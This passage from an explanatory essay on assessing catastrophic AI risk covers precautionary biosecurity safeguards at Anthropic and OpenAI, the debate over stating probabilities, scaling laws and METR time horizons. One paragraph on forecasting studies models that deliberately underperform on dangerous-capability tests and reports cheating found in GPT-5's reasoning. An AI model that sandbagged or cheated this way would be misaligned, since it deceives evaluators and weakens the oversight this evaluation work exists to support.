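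| Three days of questioning by biosecurity specialists | Substantially more risk at some steps, but critical errors remained | No fixed criterion |

Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* announced that the company would apply its stronger safeguards without having determined that the model needed them. These safeguards included classifiers, separate AI systems that block dangerous biological content, and more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model. Anthropic's policy already required stronger safeguards unless the company had determined that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold. The company therefore had to assume the capability was present unless it could show otherwise.

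Anthropic did not make this assumption for every model and threshold it tested. It ruled out that Claude Sonnet 4 had reached the same threshold, and kept the weaker safeguards for that model. It also ruled out that Claude Opus 4 had reached a higher threshold, for substantial help to state weapons programmes.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. The company treated the system as having "High" biological capability under its Preparedness Framework and activated the corresponding safeguards. It said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which was its threshold for "High" capability.

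### From a precaution to standing policy

Anthropic had described its decision as provisional, but by February 2026 it required the safeguards for every model with general capabilities similar to or greater than those of Claude Opus 4. It reserved the expensive planning trial for weaker models, whose safeguards were still in question. The February report therefore repeated the 2025 trial result for Claude Opus 4 instead of giving a new one for the more capable Claude Opus 4.6.

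According to a news story carried by the trading platform Webull, Anthropic was acting in August as though its models had crossed the threshold for significant help with chemical or biological weapons. gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 Gap Shows Biorisk* reports that Anthropic went further for Claude Mythos 5, concluding that the model met the threshold for known weapons but not the one for novel weapons. The company still introduced protections for both. If that account is right, Anthropic has repeated its 2025 precaution at a higher level of capability.

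More testing might not have settled the question in 2025. In February, Anthropic was still significantly uncertain about how much risk Claude Opus 4 and its successors posed. It did not know how skilled real attackers would be, and experts disagreed about the importance of tacit knowledge, the practical skill people gain by working in a laboratory. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, warn that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier may be falsely reassuring. One of their cases is a Norwegian ultranationalist who completed complex chemical syntheses to make a bomb. The case shows that a determined person can learn difficult laboratory work, although making explosives differs from making a virus.

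### What the assumption hides

Assuming the capability is present ignores the difference between a capability that is close and one that may never arrive. Suppose hazard A needs a capability that has a 50 percent chance of arriving and, if it arrives, a 1 percent chance of leading to disaster. Hazard B is equally severe, but its capability has a 0.1 percent chance of arriving and then a 2 percent chance of leading to disaster. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 0.5 percent for A and 0.002 percent for B, so A is 250 times as likely. If the assessor assumes that both capabilities are present, B appears twice as likely as A.

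Anyone can imagine a more powerful capability that would do more damage. If a developer assumed every such capability was present and ranked hazards by severity, it would have no reason to work on AI-designed pathogens before far more speculative dangers.

Evidence about the capability also no longer changes the estimate. If a model passed the pathogen-design test, the assessor's estimate would stay at 3 percent. A developer that kept dangerous biology out of its training data would get the same rating as one that did not. The Johner Institute makes a similar complaint about medical software, that if failure is always treated as certain, the risk of a program that works on its own will rarely be acceptable, however carefully the manufacturer builds and tests it.

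Safeguards can hinder legitimate work even if the capability they guard against is absent. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that its classifiers might occasionally block legitimate requests. After manual vetting, it exempts some users whose work requires it. In February, one large life sciences company could use up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other users had them, not counting US government users with security clearances. Exemptions reduce the disruption to biology, but they also increase the number of people who could misuse the capability if it exists.

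### Keeping the assumption workable

A plausibility screen can keep assessors from assuming the capability is present for every imaginable hazard. They might require a specific account of how the capability would lead to harm, along with test results that come close to a threshold or fail to rule the capability out. Claude Opus 4 met that standard for known weapons, but Claude Sonnet 4 did not. The screen reintroduces a rough judgement about probability, since assessors must decide whether the capability is a realistic possibility, not whether its chance is 5 or 60 percent.

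A cost test can then show whether a safeguard is worthwhile without a precise estimate. It pays for itself if the chance that the capability is present exceeds

break-even chance = cost of the safeguard / harm it would prevent if the capability is present

In the earlier example of the sceptic and the worried colleague, the safeguards cost 30 units a year and would prevent 80 units of expected harm if the model had the capability. They break even if the probability that it does is 30/80, or 37.5 percent. Assuming that the capability is present would justify them, but the sceptic's estimate of 5 percent would not. If a narrower filter cost 2 units and would prevent 50 units of expected harm if the capability were present, it would break even at 4 percent, and both people could support it.

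Developers also need a way to end the assumption. Anthropic said in 2025 that it might remove or adjust the safeguards if it concluded that Claude Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold, but it set no deadline for deciding. A fixed expiry date would force a review, though it could also end the safeguards just because nobody had finished the tests.

Under MIL-STD-882E, engineers who skip the analysis required for the most critical software must record that software's contribution to risk as "High". The programme manager must then either pay for the analysis or prepare a formal case for accepting a high risk. An AI developer could similarly treat a plausible capability as present until its tests rule it out or a named executive accepts the risk. This would give the developer a reason to keep testing its strongest models, including with the planning trial that Anthropic now runs only on weaker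 ones.

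## Declining to give a probability

The last of the five options is to give no probability and describe the evidence in words. The case for this is strongest in public policy. If a government stops a company from releasing a model because of a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, the people who lose from the decision can reasonably ask where the 1 percent came from.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody has a good estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They made the case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay for their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. A forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic by pointing to similar past events, a reliable theory or a good forecasting record, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that all three are missing.

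### No past cases, theory or record

An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from a reference class, a set of past cases such as accidents among similar drivers. Choosing one always takes some judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasters can find useful ones even for unusual political events. No country had left the eurozone by 2015, for example, but countries had withdrawn from other international agreements. For extinction from AI, people have proposed reference classes such as animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. None of these shows whether anyone can build AI far more capable than people, or whether people would lose control of it.

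A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small ones and can extrapolate from them to estimate how often large ones occur. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin harvests. This works because the system is purely physical. AI risk also depends on technical progress and on what governments do, and nobody has a tested theory of either.

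That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In a 2022 tournament, AI experts and forecasting experts spent months trying to persuade each other. Afterwards, a quarter of the AI experts still put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12 percent or more, and another quarter at 0.25 percent or less. The median forecasting expert said 0.38 percent.

A good record on ordinary questions is little reason to trust a forecaster on rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never goes below 1 percent, even for a one-in-a-million event. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the two differ on only 1 question in 100, and then only slightly. To be 95 percent sure that the better forecaster came out ahead would take around 100 million questions with the logarithmic score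 and around a trillion with the Brier score, two common ways to grade forecasts.

These figures assume that the forecasters answer different questions, which makes most of the difference in skill hard to distinguish from luck. If both answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough, or about 1,000 if every event had a true probability below 1 percent. Testing people on rare events is therefore demanding but possible. Such a test would still not show that someone good at forecasting dam failures is also good at forecasting AI catastrophes.

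Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that published estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about catastrophe may be more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score infinitely penalizes anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to guess high. Narayanan and Kapoor leave out reasons why forecasters might guess too low because, they say, the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict people's freedom.

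Narayanan and Kapoor are more hopeful about forecasting milestones, such as a model's score on a particular test, because forecasters can build a track record on them. The arrival of a pathogen-design capability could be such a milestone if someone defined it by a test. But Narayanan and Kapoor warn of a large gap between test scores and real-world effects.

### Models too simple to contain the hazard

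*Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) uses a rocket example to explain why theoretical models of AI risk may be uninformative. Alice points a rocket at the Moon, and Bob objects that the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket arrives. A model with a stationary Moon would be easy to solve but would leave out the motion that worries Bob.

One hypothesis is that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme by an AI system, would lead to human extinction. The argument for it has four steps: people cannot specify exactly what they value; a system with a slightly wrong goal would have reason to take its surroundings apart for resources; people need those surroundings to survive; and a powerful enough system would get around any restrictions on it.

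A model can test this argument only if it represents every step. Giving the system one action labelled "help" and another labelled "harm" would assume away the difficulty of specifying what people value. In the model, the system must be able to alter or dismantle almost anything, and some outcome must represent extinction. The system also needs at least one way around its restrictions, such as persuading people, copying itself or exploiting something its designers did not know.

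A rigorous analysis also requires a model simple enough for experts to find a strategy and prove that it is near-optimal. They can do this for some forms of poker, but no outcome in poker represents extinction. The real world meets the other conditions, but nobody can find and prove such a strategy for it. Experiments are also difficult because they may require building the powerful AI that the hypothesis warns about. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that the risk might be invisible to current scientific methods, whether or not it is real.

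They have not shown that a suitable model is impossible, and they acknowledge that researchers might split the question into parts simple enough to study. Mathematical proof is also a stricter standard than most risk assessment requires. But ordinary risk models can have the same fault as the model with a stationary Moon. If analysts model an attack as a fixed list of steps drawn from past weapons programmes, the model cannot include a route that only the new capability makes possible.

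### Doubts among people who build risk models

Jackson and colleagues favour quantitative models but have similar doubts. They note that the EU's code of practice calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it, and they find no consensus on what qualifies. They add that the failures of general-purpose AI are hard to list in advance because it operates in open-ended settings.

Analysts therefore model only a few scenarios, and the workshop suggested that many current methods may give only a lower bound on total risk. A lower bound can help a developer decide which safeguard to improve first, but it cannot show that a model is safe.

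Analysts also have no settled way to validate the results. They can check a flood model against records of floods, but the catastrophes in AI risk models have not happened, and the models exist to help prevent them. The workshop proposed partial checks. Analysts can test whether the most important factors stay the same when different experts supply the inputs, although this shows only that the model is consistent. They can also compare one step of the model with the results of an uplift study, which tests a real prediction, but only for that step.

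Jackson and colleagues do not conclude that analysts should stop making estimates. Two models may give very different estimates of yearly damage but the same ranking of two safeguards by how much harm they prevent, which may be all a developer needs. A shared ranking is weaker evidence if both models rest on the same assumptions. Narayanan and Kapoor raise the same objection to averaging forecasts, since most of the forecasters may share a bias.

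### Decisions without stated probabilities

Defenders of probabilities reply that anyone who makes a decision relies on one, even if they don't state it. In the earlier example, the safeguards broke even at a 37.5 percent chance of the capability. A developer that accepts the figures and goes without the safeguards is acting as if the chance were lower. Others will find that judgement harder to challenge if the developer does not state a probability.

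However, readers can infer only an upper limit from the decision. The developer's probability could be 1 percent or 30 percent. The developer may also have reasons for the decision that are unrelated to likelihood, such as a belief that the safeguards would treat some researchers unfairly.

Uncertainty does not automatically favour doing nothing, either. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction. In a reader comment on their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander asked how they could be confident of this if nobody can estimate the risk. Englander agreed that policies should be helpful even if the risk is negligible, but thought they should also be helpful if it is high.

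### How people read words such as "unlikely"

Assessors who avoid numbers usually use words instead, and people interpret the same words very differently. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) showed 924 people eight statements from US intelligence reports. Each contained "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely". Participants gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the writers meant.

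US intelligence agencies have an official probability range for each likelihood phrase. "Very unlikely", for example, means 5 to 20 percent. When study participants saw only the words, their ranges overlapped with the official ones by 32 percent on average. The overlap rose to 66 percent when the official range appeared in brackets after the phrase. A link to a table of definitions raised it only to 39 percent, and fewer than half of those given the link clicked on it. Participants' best estimates had a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points for the two "unlikely" phrases and about 13 for the two "likely" ones.

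Such variation matters for catastrophes because every row of the risk matrix shown earlier covers probabilities below 10 percent. None of the four phrases officially refers to a probability below 5 percent, so the experiment does not show how people would describe a 1 in 1,000 chance. But a review of health studies, *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, found that people took even "rare" to mean about 10 percent on average. When Anthropic called its novel-weapon scenario "highly unlikely", readers could have taken it to mean very different probabilities.

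Words can also suggest things the writer did not intend. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, gave 481 people climate forecasts that used either "unlikely" or "a small possibility". Participants thought "unlikely" meant about 24 percent and "a small possibility" about 19 percent. But 48 percent of those who read "unlikely" thought the scientist giving the forecast disagreed with other scientists, compared with 22 percent of those who read "a small possibility".

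Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people interpret numbers differently too. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone an optimist only if their estimate were about a thousand times lower. They think experts express vague fears as numbers that look precise, and policymakers take only a vague fear from those numbers.

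Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests also asking experts how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it will not. One expert might give a probability of 25 percent because 25 percent of the weight of evidence points towards catastrophe and 75 percent points away. Another might give the same probability with weights of 0.1 and 0.3 percent, leaving 99.6 percent for what nobody knows, and a single number or word would not show this difference.

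### What scoring can and cannot settle

Stated numbers also let people check forecasts. In *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024), a reply to the essay, Molly Hickman of the forecasting site Metaculus defends using probabilities in policy, partly because people can use them to see who predicts AI progress accurately. If someone gives many events a 5 percent chance, about 1 in 20 of them should happen, whereas someone who writes "unlikely" can claim to have been right whatever happens.

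People can check forecasts of some steps towards a catastrophe this way, such as whether a model will pass a particular test by a certain date, though not a forecast of extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of such steps. It is unclear whether skill at forecasting them carries over to estimating the probability of the catastrophe itself.

Narayanan and Kapoor question whether there is enough evidence that forecasts of AI catastrophe are reliable. They don't object in principle to giving a unique event a probability, and they accept that these forecasts could in theory become reliable. Tests on rare events and trials of single steps in a risk model could help show whether they have.

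Part of the objection to giving a probability concerns how people use the number, and better evidence might not settle it. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a government should not restrict freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They have no such objection to companies using forecasts privately. By this standard, a developer could use a poorly supported estimate to decide how much to spend on filters, but a regulator should not use it to ban a model.

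### Choosing a policy that works in many cases

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments can act without estimating the probability of catastrophe. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they recommend policies that would help, or at least do no harm, even if the main assumptions behind them were wrong. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) gives examples for biological attacks. Governments could improve screening of synthetic DNA orders and track access to dangerous materials, which would help whether or not the threat came from AI.

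Robust decision making is a formal method for finding such policies. Lempert's *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (2019) describes it as using computers to make better decisions rather than better predictions. Analysts start with proposed policies and run a model thousands to millions of times under different assumptions to find out when each policy fails. The research organisation RAND uses the method for problems such as water planning and coastal protection, where people do not know or cannot agree on the probabilities (*Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, RAND, 2025).

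Suppose that restricting the release of AI models costs 40 units and prevents all the harm that AI adds, unless anyone can already download a capable model. Suppose also that DNA screening costs 10 units and halves the harm from all biological attacks, unless AI can design pathogens that evade it. The table gives each policy's cost plus the remaining harm, so lower numbers are better.

| Policy | Capability never arrives | Only companies' own models have it | Anyone can download a model that has it | Only companies' own models have it, and their designs evade screening |
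|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new measures | 10 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Restrict release | 50 | 50 | 240 | 50 |
| Screen DNA orders | 15 | 60 | 110 | 105 |
| Both measures | 55 | 55 | 150 | 55 |

Without the last column, screening is the robust choice. It is never more than 10 units worse than the best policy for a scenario, while each alternative is at least 45 units worse in some scenario. This comparison doesn't require anyone to estimate how likely the scenarios are. But if AI designs can evade screening, screening alone is 55 units worse than restricting release. Using both measures is then more robust, because it is never more than 45 units worse than the best policy.

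The choice therefore depends on whether the last scenario is plausible enough to include. Someone who thought the first three scenarios equally likely, and wanted the lowest average cost, would choose both measures only if they gave the last scenario more than a 1 in 3 chance. Judging whether its chance exceeds that is easier than estimating the probability of an epidemic, but it is still a judgement about probability.

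Narayanan and Kapoor face the same difficulty. Many of their proposals, such as early-warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, would help in almost any scenario. But they also recommend making powerful AI widely available for defence, including through open model releases, while acknowledging that this could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They advise caution and readiness to change course, but recommending the policy still requires some judgement about how much weight to give the possibility of such a system.

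## Can the arrival of a capability be extrapolated from present models?

An assessor who splits the likelihood estimate needs a date or range of dates for when the capability will arrive. A developer that relies on thresholds needs one too, because safeguards take months to build. Both can look at how past models improved, and one measure of that improvement is very regular.

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, and its training loss measures how poor those predictions are. Loss falls along a smooth curve as developers add parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), training data and compute, which is the amount of calculation. Researchers call such a curve a scaling law. The most widely used form is

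*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*a* + *B*/*D*^*b*

where *L* is the loss, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the amount of data. *E* is the loss that would remain however large the model became, and researchers fit all the other constants to past training runs.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted this law to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and used it to predict the loss of models with up to 268 million. The predictions worked, but only after they had tried 256 combinations of training settings at each size; with four, they could see no law. They also warn against extrapolating much further, because estimates of *E* vary widely from one sample of runs to another. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) tested several formulas on seven large runs that used 1.7 to 5.4 times as much compute as the runs used for fitting, and the standard form did substantially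 worse than two newer ones.

Even with a perfect forecast of loss, an assessor making the pathogen estimate would have to predict a test score from the loss, then skill outside the test from the score, and then what that skill would contribute to an attacker's weeks or months of work. Lourie and colleagues report that models with the same loss have the same capabilities if they learned from the same data, but that this no longer holds when the data change, as they often do between models. Test scores are also an imperfect guide to skill. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) cites studies in which rewording a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, shifted scores drastically.

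### Gradual improvement and sudden success

Steady improvement in reliability at each step of a long task can look like a sudden jump in success on the whole task. If a task has 50 steps, an error at any step ruins it, and errors are independent, the chance of completing it is the reliability per step raised to the 50th power.

| Reliability per step | Chance of completing all 50 steps |
|---|---|
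| 90% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 8% |
| 98% | 36% |
| 99% | 61% |

A model that gets each step of a 50-step task right 90 percent of the time looks almost useless for the task, because it completes the whole task only 0.5 percent of the time. If its successors halved the error rate per step every year, the success rate would reach 53 percent in three years. Real tasks are less predictable, because a model that checks its work can recover from some errors, while a single step that it cannot do at all keeps the success rate at zero.

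Testers may also miss the early part of the rise. A model with a 0.5 percent success rate has a 60 percent chance of failing 100 times in a row. By the calculation used earlier for the valve, 100 straight failures are still consistent with a success rate as high as about 3 percent, which corresponds to a reliability of 93 percent per step. Lowering that limit to 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 failed attempts, and each might need hours of computing and an expert to grade it. A 3 percent success rate could still matter, because someone who made 100 attempts would have a 95 percent chance of at least one success, though they would also have to recognise it.

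This arithmetic explains much of a dispute about "emergent abilities". In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues used the term for abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack, and that cannot be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) gives the example of adding three-digit numbers. Accuracy was 1 percent for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8 percent for one with 13 billion, and 80 percent for one with 175 billion.

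In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues showed that some of these jumps disappear when researchers use a more continuous measure of success. In the addition example, if every answer had four digits and errors were independent, the accuracy per digit would be 32, 53 and 95 percent. This rise is much steadier, especially as the largest model was 13 times the size of the middle one. Other researchers have questioned whether the choice of measure explains every jump.

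Schaeffer's result is encouraging for forecasters, since a test that gives partial credit may reveal progress long before a pass-or-fail test does. But the harm can arrive suddenly even if the underlying skill improves gradually, because an attacker who gets 45 of the 50 steps right has no weapon.

### From loss to test scores

Research since then has mostly asked whether scores on particular tests can be predicted in practice. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) re-examined models from two existing studies and found that scores usually followed no predictable law. Some rose and fell, some had no trend and some jumped. Lourie and colleagues cite a share as low as 39 percent for tasks that scale reliably.

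Other work had more success over limited ranges. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) predicted the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute as those used for the fit, with an average error below 3 percentage points. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) used the first 80,000 steps of training to predict accuracy after 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as many. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, a curve based on loss fitted the early data well but missed the final accuracy by 9 percentage points. A curve based on measures tailored to the test with expert examples of the task missed by 0.3 percentage points.

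These distances correspond to fairly short periods. Kearns, using data from Epoch AI, shows that the compute used to train leading models has grown tenfold every 1.2 years since 2017. At that pace, growth by a factor of 6.7 takes about a year, and growth by a factor of 18 takes about a year and a half. A year's notice would still be useful to a developer that needs nine months to prepare safeguards.

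Neither method suits a capability that no model has shown. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties* leaves out runs that score less than 5 percentage points above random guessing, because they are too noisy to fit. For an undemonstrated capability, there may be no other runs. The tailored measures need examples of the task done well, and nobody has a collection of expertly designed new pathogens.

Scores can also rise quickly from near zero. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation launched *ARC-AGI-3*, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar interactive environments. People could solve every environment, but the leading AI models scored under 1 percent. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. His post *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* reports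 that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent. Nobody could have forecast this rise by fitting a curve to the March scores.

### Forecasting an ability during training

Changes inside a network may signal a new capability before any test score changes. Howe (2026) tested this in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* using induction, a simple ability to continue a repeated pattern. After reading "A B" and later another "A", a model with this ability predicts "B". Researchers already knew that before induction, networks develop a component that reads the previous word or symbol, so Howe used the appearance of this component as a warning sign.

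Howe trained 30 networks with identical settings and different random starting points. Each had two layers, while large language models have dozens. Induction appeared after 5,650 to 7,400 training steps, and the alarm came a median of 975 steps earlier, or about 15 percent of the training up to that point. Howe used half of the networks to set a forecast interval 300 steps wide, and it contained the true time for all 15 of the others. With its constants fixed in advance, the rule also succeeded on 10 out of 10 networks of a different width and 9 out of 10 trained on a different artificial language. A rule based on training loss ranked the networks equally well but gave only 50 steps of notice, so it mostly detected induction as it appeared.

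The experiment included networks that could never learn induction, because a forecaster that always raises the alarm would otherwise score well. At first there were no false alarms. Howe then designed a language in which the early component was useful for something else, and this caused false alarms in all 10 networks that could not learn induction. Combining the component with an early change in behaviour removed the false alarms.

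The fixed 975-step rule also failed when the training settings changed, since halving the learning rate more than doubled the delay. A proportional rule worked better, because the ability arrived at about 1.19 times the step at which the alarm went off. If that held for a large model whose alarm went off on day 60 of training, the ability would arrive around day 71.

There is little reason yet to expect Howe's method to work for a weapons task. It requires a known precursor inside the network, and no one has identified one for most dangerous capabilities. It also requires many comparable training runs, including some in which the ability cannot form, whereas a leading developer typically has one run of its largest model. Induction is a single operation that a tiny network can learn on one consumer graphics card, while designing a pathogen would require many abilities, as well as tools and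 information from outside the model. Howe does not claim that the method works for the most capable models.

### Time horizons

The main alternative to scaling laws tracks what models can do over calendar time and ignores the resources used to train them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), from METR, introduced the 50 percent time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50 percent success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, not the time the model spends.

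As METR (2026) explains, the estimates rest on about 230 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take people from one second to more than 20 hours. Each model attempts each task several times. METR then fits the curve

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's 50 percent horizon and *β* determines how fast success declines as tasks get longer. If *h* is 12 hours and *β* is 0.6, the model has an 80 percent chance on tasks of a little over an hour and a 90 percent chance only on tasks of about 18 minutes. A threat that needs reliable work may therefore lag well behind the headline figure.

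Models' time horizons have grown exponentially with release date. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. If the doubling time stays at *D* and the current horizon is *h*, the wait until a horizon of *H* is *D* × log₂(*H*/*h*).

An extrapolated arrival date depends heavily on the starting point. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The table shows how long after that date the horizon would reach 160 hours, about a month of full-time work.

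| Horizon in February 2026 | Doubling every 135 days | Doubling every 210 days |
|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours | 22 months | 34 months |
| 12 hours | 17 months | 26 months |
| 66 hours | 6 months | 9 months |

By March, Cotra expected a horizon of more than 100 hours by the end of the year. Starting from 12 hours, the horizon would have to double roughly every three and a half months.

The growth rate is less uncertain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated both while allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At a doubling time of 135 days, such an error would move a forecast date by about five months. METR considers the choice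 of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. For example, dropping the publicly available tasks cut the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to just over 7.

A straight line on the usual chart also assumes that every doubling of task length is equally hard. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) tested this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that took people from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

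By the middle of 2026, METR's tasks had become too easy for the models, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes longer and more open-ended tasks and adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes continued exponential progress on tasks where a computer can check the answer and weaker results on work that calls for judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, although they rated newer models "borderline above the bar" at designing them, up from "clearly below the bar"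 a year earlier.

Designing a pathogen looks more like the second kind of work, because a designer may have to wait for laboratory results to learn whether an idea works. High scores elsewhere do not guarantee success at such work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

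No one knows which time horizon would correspond to the pathogen capability. An assessor might think it could be anything from 40 to 2,000 hours, a range of 5.6 doublings, or about 25 months at the 2025 pace. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon spans only 3.6 doublings, or 16 months. Better measurement of the trend would therefore leave most of the uncertainty about the date.

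### What breaks a trend

New training methods can change the rate of progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress and checked how well each predicted later data. On three of the measures, the best fit was a pair of separate lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump, followed by progress two to three times as fast. Extrapolating the earlier line in 2024 would have missed the jump and underestimated the later rate. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems with few attempts allowed, showed no acceleration.

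Not every change of method has such an effect. In early 2025, Greenblatt saw reasonable arguments that the horizon would reach 8 hours by August, because developers were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Progress sped up somewhat, but there was no very large jump. This is the best argument for trusting the trend, which had continued through several large changes in how developers train models.

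AI may now be speeding up its own development. METR examined this in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase. A capability two years away at the old pace would be one year away at the new one, or between 8 and 18 months away across METR's range. Outsiders can't check much of METR's assessment, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

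Other breaks in a trend happen with no change to the model. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 percent of a set of software flaws. When other researchers gave the same model better tools and a better procedure, it exploited 71 percent on the first attempt and all of them with repeated attempts. Weak elicitation still affects much newer models. GPT-6.2 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 70.3 percent to 100 percent with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. A trend fitted to poorly elicited scores describes what testers managed to draw out of the models, and a new tool released months after a model can make every point on the chart too low.

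Deliberate underperformance would be harder to correct for. If a model recognises a test of dangerous abilities and underperforms, progress could appear to level off just as the ability arrives. Testers can look for signs of this in a model's written reasoning. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes using AI to review GPT-5's reasoning, which helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be deliberately underperforming. The review also found many cases of cheating. Developers can also train a model on correct answers to bring out what it can do. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this fails for abilities beyond human level, because nobody has the correct answers to train on. The same difficulty would apply to a wholly new kind of pathogen.

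### Precursor tests

Many developers' thresholds rely on a less ambitious extrapolation than predicting when a capability will arrive. Testers look for a precursor, an easier ability that they expect to appear before the dangerous one. A model that can't troubleshoot standard laboratory methods, for example, presumably can't design a pathogen. As long as the precursor is missing, the developer assumes that the next increase in scale is safe.

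Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways a precursor ability can fail to give warning of a dangerous one. The dangerous ability may follow the precursor so closely that both appear between one test and the next, for example if one improvement, such as a better training method, produces both at once. Or it may appear without the expected precursor, if the model can do the dangerous task by a route that doesn't require the precursor. In a companion paper, *Declare and Justify* (2024), they argue that developers should have to state and defend their assumptions that the precursor is necessary, that testers can get the model to show it, and that the gap between the two abilities is large enough. They think nobody can currently justify these assumptions rigorously.

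Developers can reduce the chance of missing the warning by testing more often. If the gap between the two abilities is equally likely to be any length up to six months, a developer that tests every six months has a 50 percent chance of missing the warning, while one that tests every month has about an 8 percent chance. Developers can also test partly trained versions of a model, and test again after release when better tools appear. More testing helps when the gap is short, but it has practical limits. METR needs at least one to two weeks to run a time-horizon evaluation, and a warning that comes a month before the capability is of little use if the safeguards take nine months, unless the developer delays the model.

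If a precursor does not appear before the dangerous ability, testing more often does not help, and the developer has to detect the dangerous ability itself. Barnett and Thiergart accept that a sufficiently thorough test after training could still come in time to prevent misuse, since the developer can decide not to release the model and outsiders cannot use it unless they steal it. They are less hopeful about a model that might act harmfully on its own, because training it and using it inside the company could already be dangerous.

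## How well have people forecast AI capabilities?

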